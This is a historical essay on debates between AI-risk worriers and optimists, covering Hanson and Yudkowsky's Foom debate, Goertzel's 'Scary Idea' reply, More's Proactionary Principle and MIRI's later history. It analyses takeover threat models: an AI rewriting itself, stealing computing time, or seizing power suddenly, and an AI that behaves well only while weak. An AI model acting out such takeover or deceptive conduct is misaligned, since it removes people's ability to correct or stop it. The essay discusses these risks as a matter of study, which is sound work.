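People still argue about how much this matters. One commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* thinks OpenAI did speed things up, but asks what else the warnings have caused on that scale, since most of the progress seems to come from people who barely understand the warnings. Another argues that market forces would have produced AGI sooner or later, so the real choice was whether to get it with or without a warning. This second argument leaves out timing. If safety research needs years, it matters a great deal when AGI arrives, and on Yudkowsky's premises a warning that brought the danger closer could have done more harm than no warning.

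Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. His reviewer is not persuaded, citing treaties in which much more hostile countries limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Hassabis described himself to Mallaby as succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

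## Why did Hanson, Goertzel and More reject the case for fear?

Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel answered the Institute's warning at length, while many others who heard it ignored it without giving a reason. Max More developed a general argument against precaution that, if correct, also applies to AI. All three had argued with Yudkowsky for years, and none thought superintelligence impossible or unimportant.

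### Hanson and the firm that takes over the world

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, then both writing on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, resumed the argument they had begun ten years earlier about Vinge's Singularity. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden jump from weak to overwhelmingly powerful.

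Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use the better tools to make still better ones, and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

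He then pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers would be especially useful for improving computers, and he ran a skilled team on that principle for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

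Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He thought much the same about minds. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he expected a machine's intelligence to depend more on how much it knew than on one clever design. If so, a program could not get most of what it needed by rewriting itself in isolation.

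### A doubling every month

Hanson also argued from economic history that growth had been fairly steady for long periods, with a few jumps to a much faster rate. The dates in this table and the forecast in its last row come from the debate. The other doubling times come from "Economics of the Singularity", an article Hanson had published that June.

| What began | When | How long the economy took to double |
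|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | – |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | About 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | About 15 years |
| The next mode | Probably within a century | A week to a month |

Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. If the next jump is of similar size, the time the economy takes to double will shrink from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson forecast slightly faster growth, and expected the shift to the new rate to take a few years at most.

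Hanson was still forecasting drastic change, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He thought the most likely cause was the emulation of human brains on computers, which he guessed was two to six decades away. He expected the gains to spread through the whole economy as firms bought, sold and copied the new methods.

Two or three jumps are weak evidence for predicting another. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series stopped fitting, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

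### Why Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead

Yudkowsky did not trust the extrapolation because he thought the causes behind the trend would change. All of Hanson's figures after the first row describe a world in which human brains do the inventing. Yudkowsky argued that if minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, whatever the old curve looked like. He thought he understood intelligence well enough to predict that "things should speed up here" but not to predict a specific amount, such as a halving of the doubling time.

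He expected something worse than a faster economy because an AI that understood its own code could edit it, which people had never been able to do with their brains. Scientific discoveries lead to others, and each tool helps people make more tools, but the human brain has hardly changed since the invention of farming. He compared it to a program that runs in the background and that nobody can edit. He expected self-improvement in an AI to produce either almost nothing or an explosion, with little in between, depending on how much each improvement helped with the next.

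Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later set out three possibilities, again using the nuclear chain reaction from his talk at the 2007 Summit.

- In a "fizzle", returns fall away quickly. If every tenfold increase in effort adds one unit of performance, a million times the effort adds only six, and clever machines are hardly worth building.
- In "combustion", each round of investment yields slightly more than the last, as in the world economy, and no single AI matters much beside billions of people. He attributed this view roughly to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description.
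- In an "explosion", an AI gets large returns and can reinvest them at once, for instance by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers.

How soon each improvement leads to the next matters a great deal. In the first man-made nuclear reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 others on average, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came late. Yudkowsky noted that without this delay, the same surplus would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that needs only better software to improve would speed up much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

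He pointed to human evolution as evidence that returns do not simply diminish. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this summary incredibly oversimplified. The comparison suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder for evolution to produce, but the difficulty could be quite different for an engineer, or for an AI working on its own code.

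Hanson objected partly to Yudkowsky's method. Economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades on many different cases, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out ideas such as "optimization power" largely on his own. Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that they worked. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that well-tested ideas are no help with an event unlike any they were tested on. Both points are reasonable, which is one reason the debate ran to dozens of posts without either man changing his mind much.

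### What exactly did they disagree about?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length, but Hanson listed several points on which they agreed. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They also agreed that programming it directly would take a few big insights and many little ones.

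He then said that he and Yudkowsky differed mainly on how likely a single hand-programmed AI was to go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

Whether a single project wins depends on how much faster it grows than everyone else, not on how fast growth is overall. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's research capacity. If its capacity doubles every week while everyone else's doubles every month, it overtakes the rest of the world in about 13 weeks. But if others can copy each of its discoveries within four weeks, they grow just as fast, four doublings behind, and the project never exceeds about 1.6% of their capacity.

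Hanson listed factors that affect the size of such a lead. It widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows with leaks, shared standards and the need to buy from other firms. He thought the first form of life had eliminated every rival, while farming and industry had spread to many peoples because information leaked much more easily, and this made him hopeful. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

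Yudkowsky also distinguished three kinds of technology. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody can get far ahead. In the second, progress is steeper, and rivals stay level if they share what they learn, but one of them wins if they don't. In the third, progress can jump so sharply that one more discovery lets its owner take over the world, even if everyone had shared everything until then. He put nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third.

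Hanson replied that people can make almost any contest winner-take-all by expecting others to treat it that way. He thought a group that announced a plan for its AI to take over the world was in effect declaring total war on everyone else. If AIs could not take over easily, such announcements might start a serious conflict for nothing. Yudkowsky objected that his project had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". He also thought a future with no highest authority would be much worse than one under a good authority, because rivals would waste most of the universe on defence and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing minds inside his own computers.

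Hanson conceded that he might not mind a single ruler if he could choose what kind, and said that if he were convinced of Yudkowsky's premises, he might well join him. He resisted because he put the odds at under 1%, not because he was indifferent to the outcome.

In 2026 there is some evidence about whether advances in AI speed up AI research, but not enough to settle who was right. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate very roughly that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computers if each additional point on a standard index of AI capabilities made research 15% more productive. The same rough estimate puts the recent gain at about 9% per point and rising. They also expect that an acceleration could open large gaps in power between firms of nearly equal skill, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared, but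 say that shortages of computing power or data could slow it.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had a more personal reason to answer, since he was building the kind of machine that the argument was against. In 2010 he described his current project on his blog, and people influenced by the Institute left many comments hoping it would fail. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure an AI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel doubted that this person had any direct connection with the Institute, but others had made similar comments.

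Goertzel's reply, dated 29 October 2010, is still on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He made clear that he did not object to the Singularity Institute's existence and had enjoyed every Summit. He remained an adviser after giving up the title of director of research, and said he had directed only OpenCog under that title.

Goertzel objected to what he called the Scary Idea, the belief that making progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He accepted that AGI carried serious risks and could, in the worst case, kill everyone, but he rejected the claim that this was "highly likely" and the demand for proof of safety.

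Goertzel complained that he could find no clear argument for the Scary Idea from a group so devoted to rationality, so he used its members' statements to piece together an argument with four premises.

| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people. | Reasonably plausible. But great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
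| Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them. | Human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. They are probably fairly robust. |
| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it. | Possible, with unknown odds, but very unlikely before a machine has obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. |
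| A hard takeoff from a machine without a proof of Friendliness would very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist. | Nobody knows. It depends on features of the machine that experiments will have to identify. |

The first two premises are reasons for believing the fourth, so the conclusion requires a hard takeoff and then a bad result. If each has an even chance, the risk of extinction by this route is 25%. Goertzel would have been right to say that this is not "highly likely", but most people would stop a project that had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. His distinction between showing that something is possible and showing that it is likely is a good answer to the commenters. It is a weaker answer to someone who only asks him to wait, because he said he had no strong sense of the odds and did not offer a low estimate of his own.

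His answer about values also fits badly with his own argument on SL4 that a machine's Friendliness could wear away as it repeatedly changed itself. Human values may well have survived a great deal of change, but the people who held them always had human bodies and needs.

### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Goertzel's argument about the proof was stronger. He said that a proof applies to the real world only through assumptions, and that physicists have revised their ideas about the world before. The theorem was also hard to state, because even if somebody could prove that a machine would always pursue a goal *G*, nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise *G*. Goertzel thought people learned human values mainly through practice and empathy, and that a machine would learn them best by interacting with people. Yudkowsky planned to work out what humankind would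 wish for, which Goertzel called a great science-fiction idea but "incredibly infeasible".

Goertzel sketched one design, called GOLEM, that might provably keep its original goal, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that the problem was general, and that any highly intelligent system with limited resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

Goertzel proposed learning by building instead of relying on a proof. Researchers would first make modest AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, video game characters and robot servants. They would study how these machines thought and behaved morally, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide, knowing far more than they did in 2010, whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies. Goertzel thought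 it foolish to pause before doing this research.

Goertzel also thought waiting was harmful, because people were dying every day and other dangerous technologies were coming that he suspected unaided human minds could not cope with. He worried much more about nasty people getting hold of early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He wrote that if going ahead with AGI was the Holocaust, then avoiding it out of speculative fear was "killing my grandma".

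Several of the worriers' readers replied that Goertzel's position was inconsistent. One asked how he could grant that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people valued and still not see why his project alarmed anyone. Another argued that if he expected his machine to settle on the right goals before a hard takeoff, he was working on Friendly AI himself, and the remaining disagreement was whether his method would succeed.

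A more basic objection is that researchers might draw the wrong lesson from toddler AIs, as with Yudkowsky's example of an AI trained on human smiles, which behaves well only while it is weak. Experiments on a weak AI can expose many faults, but perhaps not one that appears only when it becomes strong. Goertzel's programme therefore relies on AIs becoming stronger gradually enough for people to notice changes in their character. If he was right about that, his approach was clearly better than waiting for a theorem that might never be proved.

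In 2010 Goertzel also claimed that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil all rejected the Scary Idea. Hanson plainly did, but readers questioned whether Bostrom did. In a reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom saw a potentially major existential risk and thought governments should heavily regulate advanced AI. Goertzel's earlier claim may have been literally right, since a potentially major risk is still less than near-certain doom, but he could no longer count Bostrom as an ally.

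### More's case against precaution

More's argument is older than the other two, and its first version does not mention AI. It came out of the Vital Progress Summit, an Extropy Institute event that Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) dates to February of that year. Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey were among the keynote participants. More argued against the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties had adopted. Under one well-known wording from 1998, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof.

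In *The Proactionary Principle*, More listed six faults in this rule. It leads people to imagine the worst that could come of acting and to assume that nothing terrible will come of refraining. It distracts them from known dangers, such as infection and hunger. It ignores the harm that restrictions can do by making people poorer and therefore less healthy. It counts the risks of technology but not the benefits, and so favours nature over humanity. It puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. And it conflicts with the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the risk they could foresee. He thought that if people had followed the rule in the past, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

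More thought freedom to innovate was valuable, so the burden of proof should shift to those who wanted to restrict it. They should count what people lose by giving up a technology, treat natural and man-made risks alike, and deal with "known and proven threats" before hypothetical ones. He would consider only proportionate restrictions, and only where a harm was both reasonably probable and severe. He thought people learned by acting, and that a society that stopped experimenting would become worse at making decisions.

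This is sensible advice about chlorine, and much of it applies to any new drug or crop. If a pesticide turns out to be harmful, people can ban it, treat the sick and do better next time. Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers the cases where they can't. Two years before More, in the paper that introduced the term, Bostrom argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to learn from the error. He called for a "proactive" approach, meaning that people should look ahead and act to prevent the threat, whereas More used the similar word "proactionary" to argue for going ahead.

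Giving priority to proven threats fails in a similar way. Nobody can prove from experience that something causes human extinction, since no one would be left to record the result. A rule that puts proven threats first will therefore always rank extinction below them.

More did not ignore irreversible harm. Near the end of his list he asked people to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, and to put irreversible effects before passing ones. But he also asked them to put certain threats before uncertain ones and immediate threats before distant ones, and these instructions can conflict. Suppose a government can afford to remove only one of two threats:

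- a disease that will certainly kill a million people;
- a machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all six billion.

The machine's expected death toll is six million, even if future generations are given no weight. Dealing with the machine takes priority on expected value and irreversibility, while dealing with the disease takes priority on certainty. More does not say which criterion takes precedence. His rule that people should discount a harm they can adapt to does not help defenders of the machine either, because the people it kills cannot adapt.

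More kept revising the principle. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) told the Extropians that it had become the centre of a book he was halfway through writing. A later text on the Extropy Institute's website, also called *The Proactionary Principle*, asks decision makers to set a future point for reviewing a decision. This is good advice for a temporary ban, which they can lift if the fear proves groundless, but it doesn't help if they decide to launch something that kills everyone.

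More could answer that a ban would also lead to deaths, and that those deaths would be just as permanent. Bostrom agreed that delay was harmful, but "Astronomical Waste" argues that the loss from even a long delay is tiny compared with the loss from extinction. Someone who accepts that argument can agree with More about the third fault and still want caution. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will find More's argument much more persuasive.

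So More's rules for recoverable mistakes don't apply to existential risk, but his demand for evidence still does. People could justify almost any restriction if they only had to imagine an extremely large harm, and More was right to see that danger. Some readers took his Proactionary Principle much further than its wording requires. Econlib (2007) recommended it in a post whose writer had already defended "blanket skepticism" about impending disasters. But the principle allows restrictions when a severe harm has a significant probability, and Yudkowsky thought he was describing such a harm. A reader he had convinced could follow the principle and vote to stop anyone, including him, from building a superintelligence.

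### Where the critics and the worriers agreed

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director, took up the argument with Goertzel in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they began by agreeing that involuntary death is bad and technology can prevent it, that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course. Yudkowsky could have agreed with all of this, and More very probably could have too.

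The differences lay further along in the argument:

| Claim | Hanson | Goertzel | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could be extremely dangerous. | Yes | Yes, it could kill everyone | Not discussed in 2004 |
| One machine could take over without warning. | Less than a 1% chance | Very unlikely before a machine is obviously as intelligent as a clever human | In 1998 he expected a superintelligence to need money, allies and time |
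| People must solve the safety problem before they build. | Some people should work on it now | No, they will learn by building | No general rule, but those who want restrictions must make the case |
| Delay costs little compared with the danger. | Not his main argument | No | No |

Hanson, Goertzel and More all denied that people would get only one try. Hanson expected rivals to catch up with whoever was ahead, Goertzel expected the faults of early machines to show while people could still correct them, and More built his principle around technologies whose harms people can remedy. Yudkowsky could accept almost everything else they said and still be afraid, because he thought the first machine able to take over would leave nobody able to correct it. None of the three relied on the belief that had once made Yudkowsky want to hurry, that a sufficiently intelligent mind will be good, though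 Goertzel thought something like it might be true.

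## When and how did the circles separate?

Hanson, Goertzel and More disagreed with the Institute in public and still spoke at its conferences, so people could differ about the danger for years without parting company. They eventually separated in four ways, each at its own pace:

| What separated | First clear signs | Mostly complete |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 1998–1999, when Brown and den Otter called seed AI dangerous | 2004, when Yudkowsky warned that a badly designed AI could wipe out humanity |
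| Institutions | 2009, when Singularity University opened and Yudkowsky started LessWrong | 2012–2013, when the Institute sold the Summit and changed its name |
| People and money | 2010, when Goertzel gave up his title at the Institute | 2015, when Thiel's funding ended |
| Public identity | 2007, when Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of the Singularity | 2023, when each side had a public name for the other |

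No single year fits every row of the table. Yudkowsky had issued his warning by 2004, but the Institute had not yet held a Summit, and it later gave Kurzweil a platform at all seven. The 2012 sale divided the organisations, but Thiel kept funding the worriers for years afterwards. The 2023 quarrel was far more hostile than anything before it, but most of the people in it had never been on a mailing list together, so they were not separating from one another.

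The arguments divided first. When Yudkowsky changed his mind, the worriers gained an organisation, and most of today's positions existed by the end of the disputes of 2008 and 2010. But the division was never very clean. In 2003 Bostrom combined a fear of extinction with advice to hurry, and some people still hold views between those of the two camps.

### The sale of a conference and a name

Singularity University opened in 2009 with Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, among its founders. Scientific American's blog post *Singularity University*, published the week of the launch, teasingly recommended it to "a unique kind of smarty-pants". The university taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies at a NASA research park south of San Francisco. The Institute was also in the Bay Area, and people could easily confuse the two.

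In mid-2012 the University offered to buy the Summit. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the Institute would otherwise have gone on running it. Singularity University (2012) announced the deal on 6 December, on these terms:

- The University got the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org.
- The Institute would continue under a new name and help to produce the Summit in some later years.
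- The Institute got money, but neither side announced how much.

The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it would put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and not spend them on daily operations.

The University wanted a larger Summit that covered the same subjects as its courses, with AI and robotics alongside energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, said it was selling the Summit because the word "Singularity" had taken on a broader meaning since the Institute began in 2000, and because the money would help him hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. He told supporters that after twelve years spent largely on building a movement, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

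Neither side cited disagreement about the danger of AI as a reason for the sale. Sale announcements are usually polite, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the two sides also seemed to be on good terms. In 2013 two of the Institute's staff reviewed *Our Final Invention*, a book by James Barrat that explained their fears. One review appeared on Kurzweil's website, where about 8,500 people viewed it within a month, and the other on Singularity Hub, the University's news site.

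The most convincing explanation is that the conference had never suited the Institute very well. Timelines quotes a supporter, Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale because the Summit "was always off-topic" for the Institute and closer to the University's interests. The programmes support his view, since only about one talk in 18 was plainly about the danger of AI.

The University held no Summit in 2013 and, according to Timelines, did not continue the tradition. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* later said that nobody had heard of the Singularity Summit since the sale.

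### From outreach to mathematics

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and had chosen the new name after market research. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". In the discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one reader said he liked the new name because "Singularity" had largely lost its meaning and gave newcomers odd ideas.

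On his website, Yudkowsky told readers that the word "Singularity" had once had a much narrower meaning but had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's Law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips. "So forget the word," he wrote, and explained Good's intelligence explosion instead. It is unclear when he wrote this. The page uses the name MIRI, so somebody edited it after January 2013, but it also lists a book as due "in late 2006". He may therefore have given up on the word years before the sale.

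In April MIRI (2013) set out a new strategy: it would stop running rationality training and the Summit and do only research. It would spend less on public outreach, partly because centres at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the subject with a prestige it could not match. Within research, it chose mathematics over strategic research, which studied how AI would develop and what people should do about it. Few people could do strategic research well, and academics often ignored it because it rested on assumptions they did not share. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without believing anything about the Singularity. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

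The mathematics came out of an old argument about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky compared such an AI to Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. Likewise, he argued, a mind that could precisely modify itself should keep its goals. MIRI wanted to know whether such a mind could do so reliably, and soon ran into a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

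Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system *S* and wants to replace itself with a cleverer version that also uses *S*. It cannot foresee everything its successor will prove, so it needs a general assurance that whatever *S* proves is true. If □*P* means "*S* proves *P*", it needs □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that

if *S* proves □*P* → *P*, then *S* proves *P*.

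If *S* could give the assurance for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be useless. A consistent AI of this kind can fully trust only a successor that uses a weaker system. The same limit applies to that successor, so each AI in the line would be able to prove less than the one before it.

The obstacle is a precise version of part of Goertzel's worry about the ninety-ninth generation. But it applies to machines that accept a change only after proving it safe, and nobody knew whether anyone would ever build an advanced AI that way. The neural networks DeepMind was training at the time did not prove theorems about themselves.

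MIRI pursued the subject in workshops of four to eight people that cost about $5,000 each. At the first, in November 2012, weeks before the sale, four people found a partial way around Alfred Tarski's related theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth. In its *2013 in Review*, MIRI estimated that it had published about as much research on Friendly AI that year as in all its earlier years combined.

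Yudkowsky still wanted to build a Friendly AI after the turn to mathematics. In October 2013 he discussed plans with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and others. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says that civilisation does not seem to be handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it".

### Where the worriers went

By the time of the sale, the worriers had already found an audience they preferred. Muehlhauser wrote in his 2013 review that Yudkowsky's early appeals had attracted people interested in future technology who often could not follow a careful argument. When Yudkowsky explained why a clever mind need not have good goals, they tended to answer with whatever the subject brought to mind. So he began writing for people who wanted to reason better.

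Yudkowsky did this first on *Overcoming Bias*, which Hanson had started in November 2006, and from February 2009 on LessWrong. In February 2010 he also began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction in which Harry is a young scientist. In 2013, Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI's work. They named the Harry Potter story most often, followed by Yudkowsky's essays on the two blogs.

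Muehlhauser's staff also gave six talks in 2013, which he guessed about 195people heard. He knew of donations from only one of the talks, given to about 50 people at a meeting of effective altruists. This weakly supports his view that futurists were the wrong audience. He had no count of how many people read the Harry Potter story and did nothing, and the Summits had brought the Institute Thiel's attention and several useful academics.

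Effective altruists had noticed the resemblance earlier. In June 2010, before most people had heard the term, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that some people at the Institute considered every option for doing good and put results first, so their values overlapped strongly with his. He was slower to approve of the organisation itself, and in May 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors.

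Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and became one of MIRI's main supporters. According to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022. Two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, had together given about $1.6 million, so Open Philanthropy provided about nine tenths of the three funders' total. Thiel, who later broke with the worriers, had supported MIRI until 2015. MIRI's funding therefore shifted from a man who wanted faster technological progress to people who mainly wanted that progress to be safe.

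The Institute also lost staff. Vassar, its president, left in 2012 to start a medical company but stayed on the board. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) attributes the departure of Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, to her move to Michigan and the "sale" of the conference. She later organised Effective Altruism Global in some years, and Timelines describes that conference as having inherited some of the Summit's character.

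Universities gave the worriers a respectability that the lists never had. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg worked there until it closed in 2024. Tallinn helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, near Boston, in 2014. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most public outreach to these three organizations and to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

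That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Because it was a scholarly monograph, MIRI had expected to promote it mainly to researchers, but it became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. It is the best-known book by a former Extropian, though many of its readers had never heard of the Extropians. Near the beginning, Bostrom explained that he would avoid the word "singularity", which he and his friends had used when they first discussed the dangers of AI, because people used it in too many senses and it had gathered an almost religious, utopian aura.

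### What the optimists kept

The optimists kept the Singularity name and brand, and most of the wider programme. Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012, the month of the sale, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he still expected human-level AI by 2029. The Extropians' list continued to discuss long life, cryonics and space as well as AI. Max More kept his Proactionary Principle, and Goertzel continued building AI.

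They also kept the transhumanist societies. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the Singularity Institute sponsored the association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005. The association later became Humanity+, and Vita-More came to run it. MIRI no longer needed such a partner after 2013, though its people had not necessarily stopped being transhumanists. Yudkowsky's website still had an essay describing transhumanism as the simple view that life and health are good at any age.

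Some ties between the two circles survived the sale, even as the circles were becoming enemies. In December 2012 the Institute gave a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AI at a conference in a series that Goertzel had helped start. The winner was Bill Hibbard, who had accused the Institute of contempt for democracy on SL4 nine years earlier. The Institute also made him a research associate.

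### When disagreement turned into hostility

In 2010, some of the worriers' supporters compared Goertzel's work to the Holocaust, but few people outside the field noticed. Public hostility grew in the 2020s, when AI had become a large industry and governments were considering laws about it.

Effective accelerationism ("e/acc") began on Twitter in 2022, and its name is a dig at effective altruism. In July two of its founders, who called themselves Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published a set of principles. They argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more and more energy, that intelligence and free markets are such systems, and that people should help this process along. Even if physics explains why such systems spread, it doesn't follow that people should help them, so the argument needs a further premise about what is good. The founders also wrote that, unlike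 transhumanists, they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt and said that states should be willing to bomb a data centre to enforce it.

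That October, the investor Marc Andreessen replied to this way of thinking in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the enemy's ideas, and wrote that preventing an AI that would have saved lives was "a form of murder". Goertzel had said something similar in 2010, but as a retort to the comparison with the Holocaust. The optimists now called the worriers "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists.

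MIRI went back to addressing the public. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, reversing its 2013 choice. The main result was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in September 2025. The work was expensive for a small charity, which spent $6.51 million in 2024 and took in $1.53 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

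Only one of the leading figures in this quarrel had been prominent on the old lists:

| Who | Part in the quarrel | Tie to the old circles |
|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) | Co-founded e/acc | None known; he was a child in the 1990s |
| Marc Andreessen | Wrote the manifesto | None known, though he named Kurzweil among his "patron saints" |
| Elon Musk | Signed the pause letter | No known tie to the lists; an early investor in DeepMind |
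| Max Tegmark | Led the institute behind the letter | Spoke at the 2011 Summit |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded that institute and signed | Donated to the Singularity Institute and spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits |
| Nate Soares | Co-wrote the book | Became MIRI's director in 2015, long after the lists' best years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Called for a halt and co-wrote the book | Extropians, SL4 and the Institute |

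Verdon's company, Extropic, designs computer hardware for AI. Its name recalls the Extropians, but his theory treats entropy differently from theirs. More and Bell chose "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, whereas the founders of e/acc admired life partly because it is so good at using up free energy, which increases entropy.

### Four old friends in January 2026

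People who had known one another in the 1990s mostly stayed on speaking terms. Christine Peterson, who spoke at the first two Summits, moderated a discussion between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller in the podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller ASI risks similar premises*. Miller wanted to spread power widely and preserve human institutions as AI advanced, while Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if nobody controlled it.

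On 9 January 2026 Humanity+ brought Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Vita-More together online. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had advertised them as "Four longtime friends with different views". She complained that the debate about AI had shrunk to a choice between "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration", so she did not count herself among the accelerationists.

Two published accounts describe the recording. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a writer who declares himself "firmly and unapologetically" in the pro-AI camp. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary, longer but not obviously more reliable. The accounts mostly agree about Yudkowsky and More, but they differ on three points:

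- Mindplex attributes the remarks about whether AI is conscious to a filmed interview with Kurzweil. Stellar Moments attributes similar remarks to Peter Voss, an AI developer who opened the event.
- Mindplex makes the discussion sound like three people against Yudkowsky. Stellar Moments puts Sandberg between the two sides, which fits Vita-More's invitation, where she credits him with "analytical caution".
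- Mindplex calls Yudkowsky sceptical about improving human brains as a way out. Stellar Moments quotes him as having "some hope" for it. He may well have doubted that people should merge with AI while hoping that they could become cleverer without it.

Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence made by methods its builders do not understand would kill everyone. When More asked whether this applied only to current language models, Yudkowsky said that any other "black box" would cause much the same trouble. He had once hoped for a clean design that people could fully inspect, but after watching how companies handled AI, he doubted they would manage even that safely. He also expected little from research into what goes on inside AI systems. He compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read but who is smarter than you and still improving.

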